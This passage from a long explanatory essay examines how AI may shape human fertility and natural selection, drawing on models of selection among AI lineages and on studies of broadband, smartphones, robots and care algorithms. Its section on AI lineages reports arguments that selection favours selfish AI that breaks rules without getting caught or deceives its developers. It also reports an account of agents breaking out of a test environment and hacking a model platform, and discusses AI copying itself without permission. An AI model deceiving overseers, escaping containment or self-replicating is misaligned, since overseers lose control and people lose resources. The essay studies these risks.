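Using AI heavily could help people in most of society have more children, while insular communities that avoid it still outgrow everyone else. Suppose 45% of a population uses AI heavily and averages 1.7 surviving children, another 45% uses it little and averages 1.5, and the remaining 10% lives in a community that avoids AI and averages six. Selection favours heavy use within the first two groups, but it favours avoidance in the population as a whole, because people who use little or no AI average 2.3 children, compared with 1.7 for heavy users. For both patterns to last, AI would have to raise births in the mainstream, and most of the community's children would have to stay in it.

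The two views could also hold at different times. AI might first make families smaller by absorbing attention or prolonging education, and later make children much cheaper to raise. Hanson considers cheap robot parents a faint hope. Even if they became available, people outside the community in the projection would need about five children each to match its growth.

Insular groups might also adopt AI on their own terms, as many Haredim have done with the internet. A community could ban general chatbots but run its own assistant to teach children, match couples and discourage members from leaving. In Rainey's boundary case, where people can have children only through a particular AI system, selection would then favour people who avoid outside AI but depend on the community's own.

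## The view that selection among AI systems will decide the human future

The forecasts so far assume that people will still have the land, energy and income to raise children. Some researchers do not assume this, and expect natural selection to act on AI systems themselves. They expect the size of the human population to depend on which kinds of AI spread.

Natural selection could act on how people choose which AI systems to pay for, repair and copy. A fall in human numbers would not by itself be selection on people.

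### Wild or domesticated AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave an early version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. His first premise is that competition among companies and countries will weaken safety measures, leaving selection to determine which AI agents spread. His second is that selection usually favours selfish agents, meaning those that further their own spread with little regard for people. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will often earn more, and other companies will copy them. Selfish AI could spread this way without any developer wanting it.

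In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves and nobody sets the selection criteria.

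The danger to people comes from competition for shared resources. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later take resources that people need to survive. Such a system would not have to be more intelligent than people, just as the rabies virus changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects without having a brain. Szathmáry warns in the summary that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".

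AI can already meet the basic conditions for natural selection in the laboratory. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) finds that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation if its surroundings run and train it, much as a host cell supplies the machinery for a virus. However, once a lineage copies itself perfectly, it stops evolving because its copies no longer vary.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Hendrycks draws the wrong conclusion from these conditions. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they compare AI systems to dogs, whereas Brooks compares people living with AI to the wolves that became dogs. They judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI models to release and try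 to weed out models that deceive or disobey, so selection doesn't favour selfishness in either case.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farm animals are a poor guide to AI. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. Chess programs, however, cannot write code or use the internet. A reader of Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* points to OpenAI agents that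 broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is evidence that capable agents are harder to contain, but not that generations of selection have made them selfish. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a similar distinction in *Reply to Boudry*, writing that current systems can copy themselves without permission but did not evolve this ability.

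The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that so many people choosing what to copy is more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops, each with different preferences, and thinks this variety makes one selfish kind of AI less likely to take over. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecology until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

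Human numbers depend on whether the AI systems that spread are the ones that help people. Human control over copying would not be enough to protect them. For example, a company might control every copy of an absorbing AI feed and still reduce births because it selects versions that hold attention.

### When helping people pays

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a mathematical model of this question in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They treat AI systems that share the same inherited behaviour, such as a family of models, as a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Each running copy, or instance, can use all its resources to make more copies, or it can use a fraction c of those resources to provide a service to people, such as public health.

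In the model, a helpful lineage gains its advantage from what people do after a shared failure, which happens with probability p in each generation. Instances of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all, and people mainly restore the instances that have helped them. Making humanity better off does not give a helpful lineage an advantage over unhelpful ones, which can also use any extra data centres that richer people build.

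Suppose people make no mistakes about which instances to restore, and AI cannot repair itself. If a share f of a lineage's instances help people, its long-run growth rate is

constant + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

The second term is the benefit of help after failures, and the third is the growth lost to helping in ordinary generations. The growth rate is highest when f = p/c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, selection therefore favours a lineage in which 20% of instances help. Over 100 generations with two failures, this lineage would end up about 170 times as large as one in which every instance helped, while a lineage that never helped would die out at the first failure.

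Human mistakes and self-repair both reduce the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here s is targeting accuracy, meaning that people restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, and a is the AI lineage's own capacity for repair as a fraction of human capacity. With 90% accuracy, the second term is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, which cuts the helpful share from 20% to about 8%. If the AI lineage can also repair itself at 5% of human capacity, the third term subtracts another 0.06, and the share falls to 1.6%.

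With the same p and c, selection favours no help if accuracy is below about 86%, even when AI can't repair itself. At 90% accuracy, help disappears once self-repair exceeds 6.3% of human capacity, and perfect accuracy raises that limit only to about 20%. Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect as better self-repair if people can restore only a fixed amount of AI, because each instance then gets less human help as instances multiply. Self-repair that began at 1% of human capacity would pass the 6.3% limit once the AI population had grown just over sixfold.

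These results depend on the instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others do not, but copies of one model may well behave alike. In the extreme case where all instances make the same choice in each generation, selection would favour giving no help when accuracy is 90%, even without self-repair.

Rewards in ordinary times could push the result the other way. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours help from every instance if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's ordinary output. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 10% (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough. AI companies already earn money in ordinary times from customers who find their products useful, so the case with restoration alone is probably too pessimistic for today's market. But customers also pay for things that harm them or others, and the model counts a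 reward as accurate only if it goes to AI that benefits people.

### Selection on the habit of rewarding helpful AI

Finding out which AI systems are helpful takes time and money. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check before they restore AI, that others restore it indiscriminately, and that children inherit their parents' habit. People who check have slightly fewer surviving children as a result, but checking encourages helpful AI, which increases the number of surviving children everyone has.

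If the benefits are shared equally, people who don't check always leave more descendants than those who do, because they get the same benefits without the effort. Checking eventually disappears, and selection on AI then stops favouring helpful systems. Vaccination poses a similar problem when people rely on their neighbours' immunity to avoid the trouble of getting a jab.

Checking can survive if people who do it get some extra benefit, such as better service from the AI they support. Their growth rate then differs from that of other people by

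Gf − k

where k is the cost of checking, f is the share of AI behaviour that is helpful, and G is the extra benefit that people who check would receive if all AI behaviour were helpful. But f itself depends on how many people check.

Suppose that people who check never make mistakes, that checking leaves them with about 1% fewer surviving children (k = 0.01), and that G = 0.1. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-repair, selection favours helpful AI only if more than 71% of people check. Between 71% and 83%, there is some helpful AI, but not enough to offset the reduction in surviving children. Above 83%, people who check leave more descendants than people who don't, so checking spreads to everyone instead of dying out. If people who check are right only 90% of the time, the 71% threshold rises to 89%.

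The critical share can fall over time, because G rises as AI has more influence on human births and survival. If that influence grows quickly enough, checking may become advantageous before the habit dies out.

In this model, children inherit their parents' habit exactly, and people never change it. Even so, if the benefits were shared equally and people who check had 1% fewer surviving children, the share of people who check would take about 130 generations, or more than 3,600 years, to fall from 90% to 71%. It would take longer if the habit were only partly heritable. Outside the model, people who found checking tedious could stop within weeks, and others could copy them.

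The shared benefits are therefore a more serious problem for society than for human evolution. People have a reason to leave the checking to others whether or not the habit is heritable. A tax-funded regulator could address this by making everyone pay for the checking, which would also remove the reproductive advantage of not checking. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions and collective decisions could change their results, and call for institutions that can evaluate AI and direct resources to helpful systems.

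They also use a separate model to examine selection on people's ability to manage without AI. People who keep that ability have fewer children in ordinary generations, but only they have children in a generation when AI fails. A family line grows fastest when the share of its members who keep the ability equals the probability of failure divided by the fraction of surviving children they lose in ordinary generations. If AI fails in 10% of generations and keeping the ability reduces surviving children by 30%, the best share is a third. Selection would then favour family lines in which some people can manage without AI and others depend on it.

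However, it is hard to imagine an AI failure that would stop all dependent people from having children for a generation. If they had half as many children as usual instead of none, selection would favour no independence under Lo and Zhao's general formula. With the same 10% and 30%, selection would favour some independence only if the failure prevented more than about 80% of dependent people's births.

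### Whether the human population would survive

Selection may favour some helpful AI but not enough to sustain the human population. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human growth rate is

g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

where g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of helpful AI behaviour and d is the harm from unhelpful behaviour. E is AI's influence, which rises as the number of AI instances per person rises.

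If AI's influence can grow without limit, the human population eventually shrinks unless fb is greater than (1 − f)d. When 20% of AI behaviour is helpful, its benefit has to be more than four times the harm from unhelpful behaviour. At about 8%, the benefit has to be almost 12 times the harm, and at 1.6%, about 60 times. If AI's influence levels off, the requirement is less strict, and people survive even if no AI is helpful, provided the greatest possible harm is smaller than g.

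Lo and Zhao assumed this equation rather than deriving it from an economic model or estimating it from data. They assumed that AI devoted to copying itself reduces human births or survival, but didn't specify how. They also assumed that the human population would grow without AI, although fertility is now below replacement in many rich countries.

In the model, a shortage of helpful AI drives people to extinction if AI can outgrow them without their help. This requires little self-repair. Failures come only once in 50 generations, so a lineage that could restore only 5% of its instances after each failure would still grow in the long run if it grew by more than about 6% in each ordinary generation. But the model keeps that ordinary growth constant even as people disappear, whereas new AI instances depend partly on revenue and attention, which now come from people. The extinction result therefore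 applies only to an AI economy that no longer needs human customers or workers.

If AI cannot repair itself at all, its dependence on people protects them. In one simulation, unhelpful AI made the human population shrink, which left fewer people to restore AI after failures. The AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and the AI population then began to grow again.

Between these cases, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which a larger human population could restore more AI, so AI lineages benefited more from helping people. The runs started from the same conditions and differed only in the failures that occurred. In 52% of them, the helpful share passed 32%, the level people needed, within ten human generations. Early failures can improve people's chances by slowing the growth of AI until there are enough people for AI lineages to benefit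 from helping them.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rate, cost, accuracy and required share to see how often selection would favour enough help. They assumed no self-repair and no ordinary rewards. The helpful share was high enough in 2.4% of the combinations. Changing any one of four assumptions in people's favour raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%. A reward worth 20% of ordinary output raised the original 2.4% to 36.4%. The ranges they drew from are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival. In particular, there is no record of past failures from which to estimate p.

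Selection among AI lineages could also take much longer than the rapid replacement of AI models suggests. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that people had bred to be helpful and then stopped controlling. When each human generation spanned 50 AI generations, at least 87% of behaviour was still helpful on average during the first human generation. The typical population took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 340 to 1,260 years, to come close to the share of helpful behaviour that selection favoured.

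AI lineages that learn could change faster than natural selection alone would allow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares such selection with two other processes. In the first, AI systems pass on what they have learned. In the second, they also generate and test new versions of themselves. When learning is effective enough, the second process is the fastest and natural selection alone is the slowest. But if the tests measure the wrong thing, trying more versions only makes the lineage reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

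## Does AI mediation change who has children?

Selection among AI lineages mainly affects how many people there will be. The other views also depend on which people have children. Rainey and Hochberg expect people who are closely integrated with AI to have more children, the case for insular groups implies that such people will have fewer, and Brooks expects small effects in several directions.

A technology that reduces everyone's births by the same percentage does not change selection, but one that reduces them by the same number can. Suppose two groups average 2.4 and 1.8 children. If births fall by a quarter in both, the averages become 1.8 and 1.35, and the first group still has a third more children than the second. If the averages instead fall by 0.6, they become 1.8 and 1.2, and the first group has 50% more.

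Most of the good evidence comes from studies of broadband, smartphones and factory robots, which spread long enough ago for researchers to count the births that followed. Nearly all of it covers births in a given year, but a woman who has no child that year may have one later.

### Finding a partner

Dating apps use recommender systems, so AI already mediates many of the introductions that lead to children. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes online dating as the dominant way for younger adults in many countries to find a partner. It cites a 2017 national survey in which Rosenfeld and colleagues found that online platforms had been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013. AI could therefore affect many couples, but many of them would have found other partners without it and had as many children.

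Internet access seems to have increased marriage. *Offline effects of online connecting* (Guldi and Herbst, 2016) describes a 2015 study by the economist Bellou, who used the gradual spread of broadband across American states to estimate its effect on marriage. Broadband raised marriage rates among white people aged 21–30 by 13–30%, which Bellou attributes to easier searching for a partner. The study measured internet connections and marriages, not matching algorithms or births. Its relevance to selection depends on who the extra spouses were. Broadband weakened selection against shyness if they were shy people who would otherwise have stayed single, but it may have changed very little if they would have married two years later anyway.

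Adserà also argues, without new data, that recommender systems will pair people more often with partners of similar education. Such sorting could strengthen selection even if total births stayed the same. Suppose half of a population are graduates, and couples average 1.4 children if both partners are graduates, 1.6 if one is and 1.8 if neither is. When people pair up at random, graduates average 1.5 children and everyone else 1.7. When graduates pair only with graduates, the averages are 1.4 and 1.8. The population averages 1.6 in both cases, but the selection differential (S) on education doubles, from about 0.06 to about 0.13 standard deviations. An app would have a much smaller effect, because people already tended to choose partners with a similar education before apps existed.

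Public matchmaking services that use AI, such as those in Japan, are meant to increase the number of marriages. Counting the couples who marry through a service is not enough to establish that it does, because some of them would have married other people without it. If places were assigned by lottery, researchers could fairly compare applicants who got in with those who did not. But a service that helped all kinds of applicants equally would raise births without favouring any trait among them.

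### Broadband in America and Germany

Guldi and Herbst studied teenage births between 1999 and 2007, when broadband reached nearly every American county. They compared counties that gained coverage at different times, using 22,887 yearly observations and allowing for each county's existing trend. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered the teenage birth rate by about 2.2 births per 1,000, from an average of 47. Coverage rose by only 23 percentage points, so the effect over the period was about 0.5 births per 1,000. They conclude that broadband explains at least 7% of the fall in teenage births.

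They suggest that teenagers had less sex and used more contraception, though their results for abortions and sexually transmitted infections were too imprecise to confirm this. A teenager who avoids a birth may still have just as many children in her twenties and thirties, in which case only the later timing affects her fitness.

Broadband appears to have raised births among highly educated women in Germany. *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, by Billari, Giuntella and Stella, compared homes on either side of a distance of about 4,200 metres from their telephone exchange. Homes beyond that distance were much more expensive to connect, whether or not the people in them wanted children. The study estimated that broadband raised the chance of a birth in a given year by 13.3 percentage points among highly educated women aged 25–45. The estimate for less educated people was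 slightly negative and not statistically significant.

Billari and colleagues think the main reason was that broadband let more highly educated women work from home. It raised their chance of doing so by 29.4 percentage points, and they also spent more time on childcare. Using the internet to find a partner or look up information seems to have mattered less.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. About 7% of people in the full sample reported a birth in a given year, so an extra 13 percentage points would roughly triple the usual chance. A woman with a 20% chance of giving birth every year from age 25 to 45 would have four children on average, in a country where the average was about 1.35. The estimate also applies only to households whose access depended on their distance from the exchange.

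Still, this is evidence of a change in who has children, which the American study does not provide. The change would not necessarily strengthen selection. Educated women have usually had smaller families than other women, so extra births among them would at first narrow that gap and weaken the selection it causes.

### What happened where the iPhone worked

The evidence on smartphones points to a larger effect on total births. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple's exclusive contract with AT&T made an iPhone of little use to Americans outside AT&T's phone network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) therefore compares 914 counties where the network reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached less than 10%.

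The covered counties were much more urban, so their births might have fallen faster even without the iPhone. Myers and Hooper adjusted for this in two ways. One gave more weight to uncovered counties with similar populations, and the other to those where births had followed a similar path before 2007. They estimated that births fell by 4.5% for ages 15–19 and 3.2% for ages 20–24 using the first method, and by 8.0% and 6.6% using the second. They attribute 33% to 52% of the 2007–2011 fall in the national birth rate to the iPhone.

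The rival networks Verizon and Sprint had no iPhone until 2011, and in 2008 and 2009 their coverage made no difference to births among women under 25. Both began selling Android smartphones in late 2009, and by 2011 teenage births were falling in their areas too. One of the researchers concludes in the ProMarket article *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) that connectivity alone had no effect on births.

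These results also call for caution because the first method has so few comparable counties that its effective sample is 77, and because births to younger women began falling a year before the iPhone went on sale. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the phone had arrived in 2006, the first method produced a false effect of about 4% at ages 20–24. The second method largely passed the same test.

The iPhone's effect on births would also have to be large among the people it reached. If people aged 20–24 had paired up at random, only about 27% of couples would have included an iPhone owner by 2011. Births among those couples would have had to fall by 14–37% to produce the estimated decline across whole counties. Myers and Hooper consider this plausible, but the top of the range seems high for the effect of a phone that nobody had owned for more than four years.

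Selection depends more on the differences between groups than on the total. The table gives the estimates from the second method, which Myers and Hooper prefer.

| Women | Change in births attributed to the iPhone, 2008–2011 |
|---|---|
| All, aged 15–44 | −4.8% |
| Did not finish high school | −4.3% |
| Finished high school only | −3.2% |
| Some college, no degree | −5.8% |
| College degree | −2.1% |
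| Married | −3.9% |
| Unmarried | −4.3% |
| Having a first child | −4.3% |
| Having a later child | −4.4% |
| White | −4.2% |
| Hispanic | −4.9% |
| Black | +1.0% (not statistically significant) |

Most of this decline is shared by nearly everyone. The widest gap by education is between women with some college and women with a degree. If these were two equal halves of a population, and the gap persisted in completed family size, S would be about 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the fairly strong pressure in the height example. Even this estimate may be too high, because many women with some college were students in their late teens and early twenties, the ages at which births fell most, so the gap may reflect age more than education. Myers and Hooper have no firm explanation for why there was no effect among Black women.

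The table compares broad groups, so it could miss selection within them. According to the ProMarket article, the effect falls mainly on the young and on unintended births. If so, smartphones may have reduced the fitness of people whose temperament makes unplanned pregnancies more likely, whatever their education. Researchers cannot test this with county birth records, which don't include temperament.

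### Why refusing a phone may not help

Friends' phone use may affect whether a person has children as much as the person's own does. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) use differences in terrain to study the effect of mobile coverage on American teenage births. They describe a tipping point after which so many teenagers socialise by phone that those who would rather meet in person have few people to meet. Myers and Hooper similarly argue that if phone use stops a party from taking place, neither the phone owners nor their friends without phones find a partner there.

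If this is right, a technology could greatly reduce births while causing hardly any selection for or against using it. A teenager who refused a phone would lose nearly as many chances to meet a partner as one who used a phone constantly. Refusing would help only if a whole circle of friends refused together. This is consistent with the argument about insular groups, since an Amish teenager without a phone lives among others without phones. But it makes selection less likely to favour individuals in the wider population who avoid AI.

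It is also unclear how much of the effect came from people spending less time together. Myers and Hooper report that Americans aged 15–19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024. Yet the share of women that age who had had sex in the past month was about a quarter in both 2002 and 2017–2019, while their use of contraception rose from 84% to 94%. Among women aged 25–29, the share who had recently had sex fell from 75% to 61%. Phones may therefore have reduced teenage births mainly by spreading information about contraception, and births among older women mainly by reducing sex. Myers and Hooper could not link these national trends to phone coverage, so the trends don't show that phones caused either change.

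We also don't know yet whether the missing births were only postponed. Births to women in their thirties also fell in the covered counties, which a simple delay would not explain, but these were not the same women who had avoided births in their teens. Women who were 20 in 2008 turned 38 in 2026, so researchers will soon be able to see whether women from the covered counties ended up with smaller families.

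### AI companions

Brooks expects AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or lovers, to affect who finds a mate. They could replace human relationships more directly than phones do.

Some economists have modelled a broader version of this idea, in which better entertainment makes single life more attractive. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) applies it to Japan. In the model, better leisure technology reduces both marriage and the number of children women have, but weaker norms about gender roles have about four times as large an effect on marriage and nearly twice as large an effect on births. These results come from fitting the model to Japanese data, not from comparing people with and without the technology, which includes far more than chatbots.

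The effect of AI companions on births and selection depends less on how many people use them than on how many children those people would have had otherwise. Suppose 5% of adults have an AI partner and half as many children as everyone else. If they would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else, AI partners have reduced total births by 2.5%, and S against whatever draws people to them is about 0.11 standard deviations, which is fairly strong. If they would have had half as many children anyway, AI partners have changed neither births nor selection. Surveying users about their family size would not distinguish the two cases, because their families are equally small in both.

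The effect could also be the opposite, if talking to a chatbot gave lonely people the confidence to approach someone. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to record people's relationships before they started using a chatbot, or offer one to people chosen at random, and then follow them for years.

### Factory robots and the families of workers

Work affects births through income, free time and how attractive people are as partners. Industrial robots are the best-studied case of automation. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) compared 741 local labour markets in the United States between 2005 and 2016. Because areas that buy robots may differ in other ways, the study predicted each area's exposure from its industries in 1970 and the later spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

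An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, or 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers, lowered men's income by 5.8% and women's by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. Divorce rose by 9% and cohabitation by 10%. Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%. The overall birth rate did not change detectably, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with a rise or fall of up to about 7%.

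Anelli and colleagues suggest that robots made men less valuable as husbands by reducing their earnings relative to women's. This may not have changed who has children. If a couple who would once have married now live together and have the same two children, the births occur outside marriage instead of within it, but both partners' fitness stays the same. Selection would require different people to have become parents, and the study doesn't follow individuals over their lives.

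Swedish research comes closer to showing that. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) links population registers for 1994–2017 to the number of robots in each sector. Preliminary slides on Sweden in *Adoption of industrial robots and fertility* (2023), from LabFam, a research centre at the University of Warsaw, report very weak average effects on marriage and births. But these averages combine opposite changes in different groups. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, highly educated workers became more likely to marry and become parents when robots spread through their sector, while men with little education and women with a medium level of education became less likely to do either.

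Small changes in births can affect selection more than a large fall in everyone's births if they go in opposite directions in different groups. If robots raised births by 1% in the more educated half of a population and lowered them by 1% in the other half, total births would barely change, but S on education would shift by about 0.01 standard deviations.

Other studies also find that technology's effects on childbearing differ by education, occupation or skill. CORDIS reports that in Germany, digitalisation and globalisation were associated with more first births among people who do mental work and fewer among men who do other kinds of work. Broadband helped highly educated German women have children, and American women with degrees had the smallest fall in births after the iPhone arrived. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* finds no overall effect of robots on women's age at first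 birth, but the effect varies with the skills of the local workforce. These studies use different methods and some are preliminary, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits Rainey and Hochberg's expectation that people who are well served by a technology will have more children than people who are not.

### AI and office work

AI may not repeat this pattern, because it affects different workers. Factory robots mostly replaced physical work done by men. According to an International Monetary Fund report that Adserà cites, women and educated people are more likely to have jobs highly exposed to AI, though many of those jobs could also benefit from it. If AI raises educated workers' pay or gives them more time at home, it could increase the number of children they have, as broadband apparently did in Germany. If it replaces them, they could have fewer.

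Higher pay does not always lead to more children, because it makes them more affordable but also increases the wages parents give up to spend time with them. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a theoretical model, the effect of AI on births depends on how much it raises people's full income compared with their wages. The same reasoning could be applied to different households. Suppose AI raises wages by 10% and investment income by 50%. A family that earns $40,000 from work and $10,000 from investments gains 18% overall, while the cost of its time rises by only 10%, so it can afford more children. For a family with no investments, income and the cost of time both rise by 10%, so it is no better able to afford children than before. AI would then favour people who own capital over people who do not, regardless of how much either group used chatbots.

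Time at home could affect decisions about having children as much as money does. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom estimated that automation could replace 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks within ten years. The figure was 44% for housework but only 28% for caring for others, which is harder to automate and takes up much of a parent's day. AI could also lengthen the working day. Adserà cites evidence that some people whose jobs benefit from AI work longer hours, partly because AI is used to monitor them more closely.

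The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* concludes that AI is more likely to reduce births than to raise them. That may be right, but a forecast of total births does not show whether AI's heaviest users will have more children than people who avoid it, fewer, or about the same number.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares heavier and lighter users of AI by how many children they have had by the end of their childbearing years. That comparison would be the most direct evidence on the dispute, but researchers would also have to show that AI use caused any difference. Cause and effect could even be reversed, since parents of young children might use AI more because they are short of time.

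To study how AI affects births, researchers would first need a good way to measure people's exposure to it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that epidemiologists have established ways to measure exposure to air pollution and tobacco but not to AI. It distinguishes personal exposure, which people choose, from ambient exposure, such as an institution using an algorithm to make decisions about them. Researchers would need to measure both.

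Comparing siblings would remove some of the other differences between people. Two sisters share a childhood home and many of their genes, so a difference in how many children they have is less likely to come from family background. But they may still differ in temperament, which could affect both AI use and family size. Skirbekk, Røgeberg and Bratsberg (2024), in *Structural Labor Market Change and Fertility in Norway*, use this design to study routine work. They recorded the jobs that Norwegians born between 1971 and 1981 held in 2006 and counted their children over the next 14 years. Their sibling comparison covered 109,452 men and 96,049 women.

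It would be better to assign access to AI at random. If completed family size averaged 1.6 children with a standard deviation of 1.2, a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference, and about 88,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 1% difference. Because friends affect one another, as the smartphone research suggests, the trial might have to give or withhold access for whole towns, which would require even more people. It would also be hard to keep anyone from using AI for decades.

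A staggered launch like the iPhone's is therefore more realistic to hope for. If an AI service reached some regions several years before others, for legal or technical reasons, researchers could make a similar comparison. They could start with partnerships and first births, which would show any effect within a few years. Measuring completed family size will take much longer, because a woman who was 20 in 2023, when chatbots were first becoming common, won't turn 45 until 2048.

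## Does AI mediation change who survives and which embryos are born?

Deaths after the childbearing years have little direct effect on selection, and only about 4% of cancers occur before age 40, according to *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), by the geneticist Michael Lynch. AI that detects cancer earlier could therefore save many lives with little effect on selection.

In rich countries, few people die young enough to affect natural selection. Suppose 2% of people die before they can have children, and AI-mediated care halves that risk for half of the population. Then 99% of the people it helps survive, compared with 98% of the rest. S is about 0.005 standard deviations, a twentieth of the fairly strong pressure in the height example. If 10% died young, the same halving would give an S of about 0.03, so unequal access to medical AI could affect selection more in poor countries,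 where more people die young.

Early deaths also have different causes from later ones. *Taking Exception to Human Eugenics* (Roth and Wakeley, 2016) reports that accidents, suicide and homicide were the first, second and fifth most common causes of death among Americans aged 1–44. Together they killed more people in that age group than cancer, heart disease, liver disease, stroke, diabetes and asthma combined. Software that prevents car crashes could therefore affect selection more than software that reads medical scans. Preventing crashes would weaken any selection against recklessness, because more reckless drivers would survive.

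AI that assesses benefit claims or loan applications also affects many people of childbearing age. In a rich country, a wrongly refused loan is more likely to make someone delay having a child than to cause a death.

### Two algorithms that ration care

The best-known case of a biased care algorithm is software that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because Black patients had less access to care and less money was spent on them. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

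The Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* reports that in the health system the researchers studied, patients with the highest scores got into the programme automatically, doctors considered a middle group, and the bottom half had no chance of a place. After the study came out, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, which owns Optum, the software's seller, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. The researchers worked with the company on a version that predicted health needs instead of costs, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*.

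The study by Obermeyer and colleagues is strong evidence that software can unintentionally disadvantage millions of people, but not that the software changed selection. The study measured access to care, not deaths or births, and complex health needs are most common late in life, when most people have already had their children. If such a bias caused early deaths in one group, gene variants more common in that group would become slightly rarer, even those unrelated to health.

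Age bias can matter more for selection than other biases because it can determine whether a scarce resource goes to someone who may still have children. Since 2018, an algorithm has offered about half of the livers from dead donors in the United Kingdom to named patients. It is simpler than modern AI but has the same role. According to the British Liver Trust, the algorithm estimates each patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant, and offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference.

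Some younger patients have fared badly under this scheme. *NLOS*, a response by the patient charity PSC Support to a 2025 draft review, reports that people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, commonly report longer waits. The review linked these waits to the weight the algorithm gives to age and recommended that age no longer count as an unadjusted factor. The review is now complete, and work on implementing it will follow, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

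The algorithm that offers livers to patients may determine whether some of them live, but it affects too few people to change the population much. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 932 adults joined the non-urgent list in 2024–25. The median age of such patients is about 55, and 6–12% die or become too ill for a transplant within a year. If a quarter of the 932 were under 40 and 12% of those died or became too ill, that would be 28 people, in a country with more than half a million births a year. Even if the algorithm decided all 28 cases, it would affect fewer than one person in 17,000.

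### Better medicine and harmful mutations

Medical AI that works well for everyone could instead weaken selection. Every newborn has about 100 new mutations. Most do nothing, but some are slightly harmful, and selection normally removes them over many generations. If medicine makes up for their effects, these mutations can build up.

Lynch estimates the damage by assuming that 1% of new mutations are harmful and that each lowers fitness by about 1%:

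100 × 0.01 × 1% = 1% per generation

This is the loss if selection against such mutations stops completely. Less cautious assumptions give a loss of up to 5% per generation. Over ten generations, or 280 years, a population would lose about 10% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one.

Animal experiments give Lynch some support. When researchers kept fruit fly families to equal sizes, fitness fell by 0.2–2% per generation. In mice bred to mutate at 6.7 times the human rate, the number of offspring fell by 3.35% per generation, which would be 0.5% at the human rate. Maxwell, in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, objects that the mouse experiment tested faster mutation rather than weaker selection. This objection is only partly right, because the researchers also weakened selection by continuing each line from a single brother and sister.

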